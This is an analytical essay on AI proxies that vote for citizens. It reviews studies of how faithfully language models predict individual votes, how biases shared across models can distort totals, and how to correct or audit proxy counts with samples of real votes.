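All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives or centrists, and more accurate for participants with a college education than for those without one. The gaps remained after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of participants from each group. Such gaps can bias the result of a vote.

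### From individual choices to win rates

Gudiño and colleagues also estimated what the participants wanted as a group, by giving each proposal a *win rate*:

W_i = Σ_j w_ij / Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)

Here w_ij is the number of times participants chose proposal i over proposal j, and Σ_j sums over all the other proposals. The top line is the number of contests that proposal i won, and the bottom line is the number it took part in. A proposal that won 30 contests out of 40 has a win rate of 75 per cent. The measure resembles the Borda count, but it doesn't require anyone to rank all 67 proposals. However, a proposal can look popular because it happened to meet weak rivals.

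The researchers then tested how well a small sample could stand in for all 267 people. A 5 per cent sample is about 13 people, which gives each proposal only about 13 contests. Win rates from this sample matched those of the whole group poorly, with an R² of about 30 per cent. (R², the squared correlation, is 100 per cent when one set of numbers is an exact straight-line function of the other.) The researchers fine-tuned models on the sample and used them to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, about 50 people. Adding these predictions to the real choices raised R² to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

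The gain was larger when the models also learned from some of a participant's own choices, which supports collecting past choices as well as demographics.

This is a good result for anyone who wants to know what a population thinks but can ask only a few people. It is weaker support for proxies, since a group total can be right when many individual predictions are wrong. R² also does not capture some errors. It would still be 100 per cent if every predicted win rate were halfway between the true rate and 50 per cent.

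The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, giving it a summary of the programme of each participant's preferred candidate. The fine-tuned version did better. But a candidate's programme contains nothing about the individual citizen, so this comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning works better than giving the model a detailed personal profile.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

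*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 class at Stanford's business school in which thirty undergraduates trained AI proxies for themselves. Before the class, they voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the instructors would later use these votes to test the proxies. Each student then talked to Claude about how they would vote and why. The software copied a file of their answers into the instructions of an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, without fine-tuning the model.

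The agents agreed with their students on 62 per cent of the votes, on average. Two agents got all ten right.

One of these belonged to a student who began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that Claude kept returning to subjects her paragraph had already covered. She asked it for ten quick questions that would be hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions, then told Claude to interview him about his values and argue with his replies. Claude occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he responded.

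Two other students tried methods that sound just as sensible, but neither of their agents got a perfect score. One student wrote five long answers that set out rules, with exceptions, for whole areas of policy. The other had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" of her values based on them.

The article puts the odds of two perfect scores at something like 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. A coin-flipper gets ten out of ten with probability p = 1/1,024, and the chance that at least two of 30 do so is

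1 − (1 − p)³⁰ − 30p(1 − p)²⁹

which is about 1 in 2,450. The published figure fits 22 agents, so perhaps the class scored only 22.

The average agent did better than a coin flip, so coin-flipping is the wrong comparison. If all 30 agents had had the same 62 per cent chance of getting each vote right, at least two perfect scores would turn up in about one such class in 38. That is still unusual, which suggests that some agents were better than others. But it doesn't show that the students' methods were the reason, because each method had only one user and some students may have been easier to predict. Ten votes is also a very short test, since an agent with a true fidelity of 75 per cent would get all ten right about one time in 18.

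### How to read a fidelity figure

If 80 per cent of citizens favour a measure, a proxy that always votes yes scores 80 per cent for fidelity, even though it uses no information about individual citizens. Reporting fidelity separately for supporters and opponents reveals the problem, because the proxy scores 100 per cent for supporters and 0 for opponents.

The same thing happens over a long ballot if a proxy always votes with the expected majority. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of some simpler predictors on the same votes:

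- the majority answer on each measure, taken from a sample of other citizens
- the same model with no information about the citizen
- the same model with only a party label or demographic description
- the citizen's own earlier answers to the same questions

The Stanford figure of 62 per cent was reported without any of these. If the students had split 70 to 30 on the average proposal, a rule that always predicted the majority's vote would have scored 70 per cent, higher than the agents did.

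*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) made this kind of comparison on four public datasets, including an American election survey. Its baseline prediction for each person was the average of other people's answers to the question. The baseline beat the language models on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

They then subtracted the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, leaving only each person's differences from the average. The models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the remaining variation. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent with no information about the person, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full record of earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. When the researchers matched each person with someone else's predictions, the figure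 fell almost to zero, so the models were using the personal information, but it helped them predict only a little of how people differ.

Fine-tuning didn't help. Two models captured less of what was distinctive about each person's answers after fine-tuning than before. In a collection of social science experiments, another fine-tuned model explained 7.6 per cent of individual differences in the studies it had trained on and 0.7 per cent in new ones.

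The results for policy questions are more encouraging for voting. On ten questions about which policies participants supported, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people, compared with less than 1 per cent on 29 questions about other things. Policy views may be easier to predict than most other differences between people, or the surveys may have happened to contain more information about policy views.

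Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical regression to the same records, and it explained two to three times as much of the individual variation as the language model did. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other people's answers to each question. But a town that asks a sample of citizens to vote on every measure would have those answers too, so it should check whether it needs a language model to predict the other votes.

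Some votes are easier to predict than others. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict how survey respondents had voted in three American presidential elections. It predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, but its vote shares for some groups were off by 10 points or more. The profiles included each voter's ideology, and all the respondents had chosen between a Democrat and a Republican, so a rule based on ideology alone would probably do well too. Leaving gender, education or race out of the profile did not lower the accuracy. A proxy voting on forty local measures would rarely have as strong a clue as ideology was in these elections.

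### People disagree with themselves

Citizens do not always answer the same question the same way. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so a proxy that matches 72.8 per cent of their answers is more accurate than that figure alone suggests.

Researchers sometimes divide the proxy's figure by the retest figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, reported that the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves, which is easy to misread as 85 per cent of answers correct. The same division gives 76 per cent for the model that had only demographic data.

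A better summary measures how far a proxy has moved from the baseline towards the citizen's own consistency:

(proxy − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, people scored 81.6 for matching their own earlier answers when they answered again. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored 75.6, and the language model scored 72.7. The model reached 89 per cent of the participants' own consistency but did worse than the average answer, which ignores who each person is. On a scale where the average answer is 0 and the participants' own consistency is 1, the model scored about −0.5.

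Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on how often a proxy can agree with a person, however. Someone who says yes to a measure 80 per cent of the times she is asked, and no otherwise, gives the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a proxy that always says yes agrees with her 80 per cent of the time.

Gudiño and colleagues report "test-retest" reliability of 95 per cent for the Brazilian data, but they estimated it by comparing separate groups of participants. Nobody made the same choice twice, so the figure does not measure how settled each person's preferences were.

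### What interviews miss

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested interviews against two of these baselines. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions, then three to five follow-ups based on their replies. The participants typed their answers in about an hour, then responded to 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted their responses. Most of the dilemmas had three or more possible answers, so the scores are lower than they would be for yes/no votes.

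| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the whole interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 38.8% |

The interview made almost no difference, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about three points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones.

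Su and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to look for the cause of the wrong predictions. For 85 per cent of those on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the participant's answer over the alternatives. People had talked about their values and habits in general, but rarely about what they would do when two values conflicted. No person checked these judgements, although a second AI model mostly agreed with them.

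These results may not conflict with the nine-point gain that Park and colleagues got from interviews, because that gain was over a demographic description and doesn't show how the interviews would compare with the majority answer. Su and colleagues also used shorter interviews, far fewer people and personal dilemmas instead of survey questions. Their study is a reason to test an interview before relying on it, and perhaps to ask about trade-offs that resemble the ballot. For example, "Would you give up thirty parking spaces for a bus lane?" is more useful to a proxy than "What do you value in a town?"

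An interview can also change the preferences it is supposed to record. A question that mentions the lost parking spaces can lead to a different answer than one that mentions faster buses. The Stanford student who asked Claude to argue with him may have ended the session with slightly different opinions. Another student asked Claude what it had assumed about him, and it replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions. He thought this was exactly right, though he had never said it. Claude may have identified a view he already held, or he may have accepted the description because it appealed to him.

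Whether people vote before or after the interview affects how such changes show up in the test. The Stanford students voted before their interviews, so an interview that changed a student's mind would make the agent look less faithful. The participants in the other study answered the dilemmas after their interviews, so the same effect would have made the predictions look better. A designer can measure the effect by randomly assigning half of a test group to vote before the interview and the other half to vote after it. If support for the bus lane is 50 per cent in the first half and 58 per cent in the second, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the interview has raised support. That is a defect if the aim is to match the ballots citizens would cast today, but if the aim is to match considered ballots, some change is acceptable, provided that the interviewer presents both sides.

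### Citizens with no settled view

On many questions, a citizen may have no preference for an interview to find. Students in the Stanford class, for example, weren't sure what they thought on many issues, and sometimes felt that Claude was doing the thinking for them.

A proxy can easily hide a citizen's indecision. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to language models playing survey respondents. On a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93, while published studies of real people average 0.78. So a proxy may give the same firm answer every time even if the citizen would waver, and its consistency is not evidence that she has made up her mind, because it comes from the model.

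The practical remedy is to ask the citizen some of the questions twice, a few weeks apart, and to accept "I don't know" as an answer. If she contradicts herself on a subject, she has no stable preference for the proxy to match, and its vote would mostly reflect the model's tendencies or the wording of the last question she saw.

### When a proxy should ask or abstain

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a simple rule for when a "digital twin", which answers survey questions for a participant, should hand a question back. If the model assigned its answer a probability above 75 per cent, the software enters the answer in the form and marks it as the twin's. If the probability is lower, the participant has to answer.

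The rule works well only if the model's probabilities are reliable. A model is *well calibrated* if its predictions are right about as often as it reports, so that those given a 75 per cent probability are right about 75 per cent of the time. In their 2023 study, Small and colleagues found good calibration when models predicted votes from earlier votes, but a designer would have to check this again for each model and each kind of ballot. A quotation supporting a prediction is a poor substitute for this check. In the study by Su and colleagues, GPT-5 quoted the interviews to justify its predictions, yet it was scarcely more accurate where the interview contained relevant evidence (43 per cent) than where it didn't (41 per cent). Su and colleagues advise against letting such agents make value-laden choices without checking with the people they represent.

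A proxy can vote much more accurately if it asks the citizen about the measures on which it predicts her vote poorly, and this takes a moderate amount of her time. Suppose a proxy is 95 per cent accurate on 60 measures and 60 per cent accurate on another 40. If it votes on all 100 without asking, it gets 81 right. If it asks her about the 40, it gets 97 right, assuming she answers as she would have voted.

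Abstaining is harder to justify numerically. If 100 supporters of a measure have proxies that are each 60 per cent accurate, the proxies will cast about 60 votes in favour and 40 against, a net gain of 20 for the side the citizens support. If the proxies abstain, the gain is zero. By this reasoning, any proxy more accurate than a coin toss should vote. But this assumes that the model is no worse than a coin toss for anyone, and a model that leans one way could be right about most supporters and wrong about most opponents. A citizen also may not want a vote cast in her name on little more than a guess.

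Abstention can also be unfair. If proxies abstain whenever they are unsure, they will abstain more often for the people they predict badly, who in the Brazilian experiment were conservatives, centrists and people without a college education. A confidence threshold that seems cautious for each citizen would then reduce turnout among these groups. Having proxies ask citizens when unsure avoids this only if those citizens reply, so the designer should compare abstentions and unanswered questions across groups in a trial before the vote.

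## How a bias the proxies share changes the result

Proxies will cast some wrong ballots however well they learn their citizens' preferences. Whether those ballots change the result depends more on which side they help than on how many there are.

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose citizens choose between options A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. The proxies misread A's supporters at rate a, so a fraction a of those supporters have a proxy that votes for B. They misread B's supporters at rate b. A's ballots then come from two groups: A's own supporters whose proxies read them correctly, p(1 − a) of the electorate, and B's supporters whose proxies got them wrong, (1 − p)b. The share of ballots for A is therefore

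m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If both error rates equal e, this simplifies to

m − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Equal errors shrink A's lead without reversing it as long as e is below one half, but unequal errors can reverse it. In this table A's true support is always 52 per cent.

| A's supporters misread | B's supporters misread | Ballots that are correct | Counted support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 91% | 51.6% |
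| 30% | 30% | 70% | 50.8% |
| 12% | 6% | 91% | 48.6% |
| 6% | 12% | 91% | 54.6% |

We can't tell from average fidelity whether a set of proxies is safe to use, because proxies that are right 91 per cent of the time can elect the wrong candidate even when proxies that are right only 70 per cent of the time elect the right one.

Setting m to one half gives the true support that A needs in order to win:

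p = ½ + (a − b) / (2(1 − a − b))

If proxies vote wrongly for 12 per cent of A's supporters and 6 per cent of B's, A needs the support of 53.7 per cent of citizens to win. This is in effect a supermajority requirement for A alone, which breaks May's condition of neutrality even though the counting rule is plain majority. A would still win with a large enough majority. If 60 per cent of citizens preferred A, the count would give it 55 per cent.

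### Why more voters do not help

Random errors tend to cancel out in a large electorate, but a difference between a and b doesn't. In the third row of the table, assuming for now that the proxies' mistakes are independent, a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. A still wins a majority by chance about one time in four with 100 citizens, but only about one time in 17 with 1,000 and about one time in a million with 10,000.

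This may seem to contradict Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies when each member of a group picks the right answer to a yes/no question with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

For proxies, the "right answer" is the option that most citizens prefer. The theorem requires m, the probability that a randomly chosen citizen's proxy votes for that option, to be above one half. In the example, m is 48.6 per cent, even though a proxy's accuracy about its own citizen is 91 per cent. When m is below one half, the theorem implies that adding more proxies makes the majority less likely to choose the option most citizens prefer.

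The theorem also requires votes to be independent, and delegation can make them dependent even when the voters are human. In the model in *Liquid Democracy* (2018), by Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia, a question has a correct answer, and voters may delegate only to people they know who are more likely than they are to get it right. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is almost never wrong. If they all delegate to one neighbour who is right 80 per cent of the time, each ballot is more likely to be right, but the group is now wrong one time in five. Kahng and colleagues proved that when voters decide whether to delegate using only local information, no method can both guarantee improvement in some cases and avoid real harm in all cases. The harm arises when a few people hold many of the votes, and a centrally imposed cap on the number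 each delegate may hold can help.

A million proxies running on one model concentrate influence in a similar way, even though no citizen has delegated their vote to another. The concentration is weaker than in the example because each proxy also has its own citizen's data, but it is harder to see because the count still shows a million separate ballots.

### A small correlation in a large electorate

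Suppose a model reads the phrase "traffic calming" more favourably than most people do. It will push many ballots towards yes on a measure that contains the phrase, and another phrase may push them towards no on the next measure. Over many measures these errors favour neither side, but they don't cancel within any one measure.

The usual way to describe this is the correlation ρ between the errors of two proxies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. Let σ² be the variance of one proxy's error. With n independent proxies, the variance of the average error is σ²/n. With correlated errors it is

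(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

because each error also moves slightly with the n − 1 others. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent proxies, the *effective number*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a million proxies with a correlation ρ of 0.01, the effective number is almost exactly 100. Ten million proxies would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

In the first row of the table, the proxies misread 9 per cent of each side, and A should get 51.6 per cent of the ballots. If a million proxies make errors independently, the count will typically differ from this by 0.03 percentage points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.01, it will typically differ by about three points, and A will lose more than one time in four. Someone comparing two proxies at a time would never notice a correlation this small. It shows up only when a whole count is compared with real votes.

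### Chatbots as voting aids

Evidence of one-sided error comes from tests that give a chatbot a voter's political views and ask it to name a party. A proxy's task is similar, although it usually votes on measures instead of parties.

The Dutch data protection authority based its warning before the October 2025 election on a test of four well-known chatbots. The authority used the statements from two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It then asked each chatbot which three parties best suited each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

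The chatbots over-recommended two parties, the far-right PVV and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' statement *AP warns* (2025), one or the other came first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in more than 80 per cent for one of the chatbots. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as about 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the profiles had been spread evenly over 15 parties, these two would have been the right answer about 13 per cent of the time. Four other parties hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

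The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots recommended the large party on the left to progressive profiles and the large party on the right to conservative ones, and almost never recommended a party in the centre. Because this error runs in both directions, a designer who checked only the left's and right's totals might miss it, even if most centrist voters' ballots had gone to other parties.

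A test during Hungary's 2026 election found a larger gap between two sides. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote five voter profiles, one for each party with a national list. For each of two types of question, it ran every profile ten times through ChatGPT and ten times through Gemini. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza, the main opposition party, in 90 per cent of the tests with a detailed profile of a Tisza supporter. It did far better with the profile of a supporter of Fidesz, then the governing party. Adevărul's *Avertisment privind viitorul democrației* reports that when asked directly whom to vote for, ChatGPT named Fidesz as the only choice about half the time and as the main choice in the other runs.

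In the error formula, a is about 0.9 for Tisza and b is close to 0 for Fidesz. Proxies with those rates would have cast only about a tenth of Tisza supporters' ballots for the party, in an election it won by a wide margin. The figures are rough because they come from a few invented profiles, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had engineered it. One possible explanation they give is that the models' training data may have contained little about Tisza, which rose quickly after 2024. The same problem could affect a new local party, or any proposal that nobody had written about before the model's training ended.

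### What a model falls back on

When a proxy has little information about its citizen, its vote depends more on the model's defaults. Researchers can observe these defaults by asking the model for a recommendation while giving it almost no information about the voter.

Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes such a test in Spain in January 2026. The researchers put 61 questions, such as which party to vote for if housing is the main concern, to five AI assistants in four languages, making 1,220 queries in all. ChatGPT recommended a party in 43 per cent of its answers and Grok in 36 per cent, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90 per cent of the time. PSOE, the Spanish Socialist party, was the most frequent recommendation from each assistant and in each language.

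In a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, two of the same brands agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* covers the study, which was run by Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Convovo required each model to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent.

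The American study ran its models through the interface that companies offer to developers. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect what its users see. But a proxy service would probably use the developer interface too, and it would have to require an answer because a ballot can't record a hedged one.

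Personal data should weaken these defaults, but it may introduce new errors. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton study. Just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked election questions from their own accounts, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

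The researchers repeated the test with 167 users a week after the election, and the movement was slightly smaller and no longer clearly different from chance. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) adds that ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to questions about whom the user should have voted for. Most of those candidates were Democrats, and memory made no substantial difference. So when the model did name a candidate, the default seems to have outweighed what it knew about the user.

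A designer wants a proxy to move somewhat towards the citizen's party, but this movement becomes an error when the citizen disagrees with her party on a measure.

### Narrowed opinion

A model can also produce a wrong total even when it gets each group's typical view right, if it makes the group's members too alike. Suppose 52 per cent of a town's citizens back a party that supports a measure, but a fifth of them oppose it. A tenth of the other 48 per cent support it. True support is 46.4 per cent, so the measure should fail. If every proxy votes the way most people in its citizen's party do, counted support is 52 per cent and the measure passes. About 85 per cent of the ballots are correct and the model has no political lean, but the total is wrong because the model leaves out dissenters, and more of them were on one side.

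Researchers have known for some years that simulated respondents tend to be too uniform. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reviews the earlier work. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that the opinions models gave differed substantially from those of many demographic groups. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models misportrayed the groups and flattened the differences within them.

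Zhang and colleagues' own experiments concern business decisions, such as how much stock to order, not politics. They gave models including GPT-4, LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 the tasks from nine published experiments with people. The models usually reproduced the main effect, for example that sellers ask a higher minimum price when an auction has more bidders. But the spread of the models' answers was often wrong. They missed extreme answers and cases where people's answers formed two or more separate clusters. Missing those clusters would matter most for a vote on a divisive question.

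Changing the sampling settings, such as temperature, brought the spread closer to that of people. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in some experiments and made things worse in others. These were older models without personal data. Having that data ought to make proxies more varied. But a better spread would not be enough, because proxies could produce the right number of dissenters and still assign the dissent to the wrong citizens.

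### Would a choice of models help?

If different models made unrelated errors, Hidalgo's open marketplace of algorithms would protect the total as well as the citizen's freedom of choice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public ranking of models. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second ranking, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random picking.

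This agreement was only two percentage points higher between models from the same company on Helm, and seven points higher on the other ranking. Accuracy mattered at least as much on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others' mistakes about five points more often. Citizens who choose the most accurate models may therefore get models that make many of the same mistakes.

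Models with different brand names can also be nearly identical. On Helm, when a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Unlike quiz questions, political preferences have no correct answers, so these figures can't be applied to them directly. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a judgment of preference. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because the researchers compared all the models with the same human ratings, and any quirk in a human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

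ChatGPT and Grok had the same political lean in Spain but opposite leans in the United States. Whether using a mix of models helps may therefore depend on the country and the question.

Suppose a million citizens divide equally among five models, and the errors of two proxies on the same model have a correlation of 0.01. If errors on different models were unrelated, the effective number would rise from 100 with one model to about 500. If the correlation between models were 0.006, it would rise only to about 147, and adding more models could never raise it above 167. Any interview questions or instructions that all the proxies share add to the correlation between models, and letting citizens choose among models does not reduce that part of it.

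Opposite leans cancel only if they affect equal numbers of ballots. Suppose one proxy in ten knows so little about its citizen that it casts its model's default vote. If 70 per cent of these proxies run on a model that favours A and 30 per cent on one that favours B, A gets 7 per cent of all ballots this way and B gets 3. If the citizens behind those ballots are evenly divided, this shifts the margin four points towards A because more proxies use the model that favours it. Most people would probably keep whichever model came with the service, so the operator's choice of default model would matter a great deal. If citizens instead chose a model that shared their politics, its default vote would more often be right for them, but more often wrong for those who disagree with their side on the issue.

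Using several models is more useful for detecting error than for removing it. If an operator assigns citizens to models at random, the true level of support should be nearly the same in every group. With 10,000 citizens per model, chance alone would rarely make two groups differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points. A larger difference means that at least one model is misreading people. A smaller difference doesn't show that the models are accurate, since models with the same bias would agree. Random assignment also prevents citizens from choosing their model, so a designer might use it only in a trial.

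### Correcting the count with real votes

The only reliable way to find an error the proxies share is to ask some of the citizens to vote for themselves. Another AI model can't replace those citizens. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, those less accurate than the reference model scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

The operator draws citizens at random and asks them to vote on the measure before they see what their proxies did. With the error rates of 12 and 6 per cent, a sample of 1,000 might look like this:

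| | Proxy voted A | Proxy voted B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen voted A | 458 | 62 | 520 |
| Citizen voted B | 29 | 451 | 480 |
| Total | 487 | 513 | 1,000 |

The rows give the error rates: 62 out of 520 for A's supporters and 29 out of 480 for B's. Once the operator knows a and b, it can solve the error formula for true support:

p = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

The full count gave A 48.64 per cent, so p = (0.4864 − 0.06) / 0.82 = 0.52, and A wins once the bias is corrected. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

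Reusing error rates from an earlier measure saves asking people again, but it is risky because the formula is sensitive to mistakes in the rates. If the operator assumed that both rates were 9 per cent, it would calculate A's support as 48.3 per cent and confirm the wrong winner, although each rate was only three points off. Error rates can change by that much between a measure about parking and one about schools. The formula also becomes useless as a + b approaches 1, because the proxies' ballots then contain almost no information about how people would vote.

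A more robust method is to estimate the average error directly from real votes on the measure, without using the rates. In the sample, 520 citizens voted for A but only 487 of their proxies did, so the proxies understated A's support by 3.3 points. The operator adds 3.3 points to A's share of the full count and gets 51.9 per cent.

The sample can be smaller than an ordinary poll, because the proxies' ballots already account for much of the variation between people. To be within two percentage points 19 times out of 20, the operator needs

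n = 1.96² × V / 0.02²

citizens, where V is the variance of what it is averaging. For a plain poll, V is p(1 − p), or 0.2496, and n is about 2,400. For the difference between each citizen's vote and the proxy's, V is the share of wrong ballots minus the square of the average error, 0.0912 − 0.0336², or about 0.090. That makes n about 865. These numbers barely depend on the size of the electorate, unless it is small. Gudiño-Rosero found a similar advantage in the Brazilian data.

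The saving depends on fidelity. If a quarter of the ballots are wrong, V is about 0.25 and the proxies save nothing. At the 62 per cent fidelity of the Stanford students' agents, the operator would need around 3,650 real votes, far more than for a plain poll. It can avoid this by giving the proxies less weight:

estimate = sample's real votes + λ × (full proxy count − sample's proxy votes)

Each term here is A's share. Setting λ = 1 gives the direct correction, and λ = 0 gives a plain poll. The best λ depends on how closely the proxies' votes track the citizens'. In the example it is about 0.82, which lowers the number of real votes needed from 865 to about 790.

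With A at 52 per cent, however, a margin of two points either way only just excludes a tie. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, about 3,460. The people who answer, not just those invited, also have to be a random sample. If they are the ones who talk to their proxies most, the proxies will look more faithful than they are. A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out between groups. To check five groups separately with the same precision and error rates, the operator would need about 865 people from each.

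For a ballot of 100 measures, 865 real votes on each comes to 86,500. If every sampled citizen answers ten questions, that takes 8,650 people. A poll without proxies would take about 24,000. The proxies cut the sample by about 15,000 people, but a designer should ask whether that saving justifies building them.

### The price of a corrected total

The corrected total differs from the sum of the proxies' ballots. An observer who adds up the ballots in the example finds that B won with 51.4 per cent, but is then told that A won because of a calculation from a sample. Although the calculation is sound, supporters of B might reasonably feel cheated.

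The correction also changes who has influence. In an electorate of a million, changing one proxy's ballot moves the total by a millionth. With the direct correction, changing one sampled citizen's own vote moves it by one part in 865, over a thousand times as much. The procedure treats citizens equally in that everyone has the same chance of being sampled, but once the sample is drawn, a few hundred people can decide a close vote, which makes them worth bribing or pressuring. Their names would have to stay secret, which would make the sample harder for others to check.

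Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models can strengthen public discussion but should stay out of formal democratic decisions altogether. In their view, people with conflicting interests and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes, and a model should not replace those procedures. A statistical correction strengthens this objection because few citizens could check the choice of λ, whereas anyone can add up the ballots of a million proxies.

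Leaving a known bias in place isn't fair either, so the sample is probably better used as an audit. Some American states audit voting machines by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's count. If the sample doesn't support the announced winner strongly enough, officials count the ballots by hand. A proxy vote could follow a similar rule, published in advance. If the sample left little doubt that the proxies' winner was also the citizens' choice, the proxies' count would stand. Otherwise, the citizens would vote on the measure themselves.

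In the example, the count favours B and the sample favours A, so the measure would go to the citizens. With 865 real votes, nearly every measure with true support between 48 and 52 per cent would also go to them. The proxies would decide only the measures on which one side has a clearer majority.

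## Fixing which answer counts: regeneration and choosing among runs

A proxy can produce a different ballot on each run, so whoever chooses which one counts has some power over the result. A citizen can ask her own proxy to answer again. The operator can rerun the whole vote with the same specification, or change the specification first, for example by rewording the instructions. These three options give very different amounts of power.

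### When a citizen asks again

Suppose a proxy picks option A 30 per cent of the time and option B otherwise. The chance of getting A at least once in k tries is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

which is 51 per cent for two tries and 83 per cent for five. So anyone willing to press "try again" a few times can usually get a ballot for A from a proxy that favours B.

This is harmless if the citizen wants A, because she is correcting a proxy that misread her, though it would be simpler to let her mark A herself. Asking again is also legitimate if she changes something the proxy relied on. For example, it may have assumed that she drives to work, when she sold her car last year.

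Regeneration is harder to defend when she has no view on the measure and asks again without changing anything. She will probably stop at the first answer that sounds right, and a language model can write a plausible case for either side. Suppose each run has a 30 per cent chance of producing A, and she accepts A at once but asks one more time if she first sees B, because B surprises her. Her chance of casting a ballot for A rises from 30 to 51 per cent, although the proxy has no new information about her. The opinion then comes from the model, and she contributes only a mild reaction to it. Gudiño-Rosero warns that citizens who trust their digital twins may care less about understanding what they are voting on, which would make such ballots more common.

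A designer can separate these situations by asking the citizen how she would vote before showing her the proxy's answer. If she has a preference, it becomes her ballot, since she should be free to overrule her proxy. If she corrects her data, the proxy answers once more. If she has no preference and corrects nothing, running the proxy again adds no information about her, so the first answer should stand or the proxy should abstain.

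### Why interim totals should stay hidden

Even honest corrections can elect the wrong option if one side makes more of them. A visible running total encourages this imbalance because the side that is behind has more reason to check its ballots. Suppose 48 per cent of citizens want A, the rest want B, and the proxies misread 9 per cent of the people on each side. The count gives A 48.4 per cent, so B is rightly ahead. If half of the misread A supporters correct their ballots and no B supporters do, A's share rises to 50.5 per cent and A wins, even though most citizens want B.

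Habermolt recounts after every edit and displays the current winner, which suits a discussion that may never close. A binding vote should hide the totals until the correction period ends. The Council of Europe's first standards for electronic voting (2004) required systems to keep votes "sealed until the counting process". The operator shouldn't see the totals early either, because it could then extend the deadline if its preferred side were behind.

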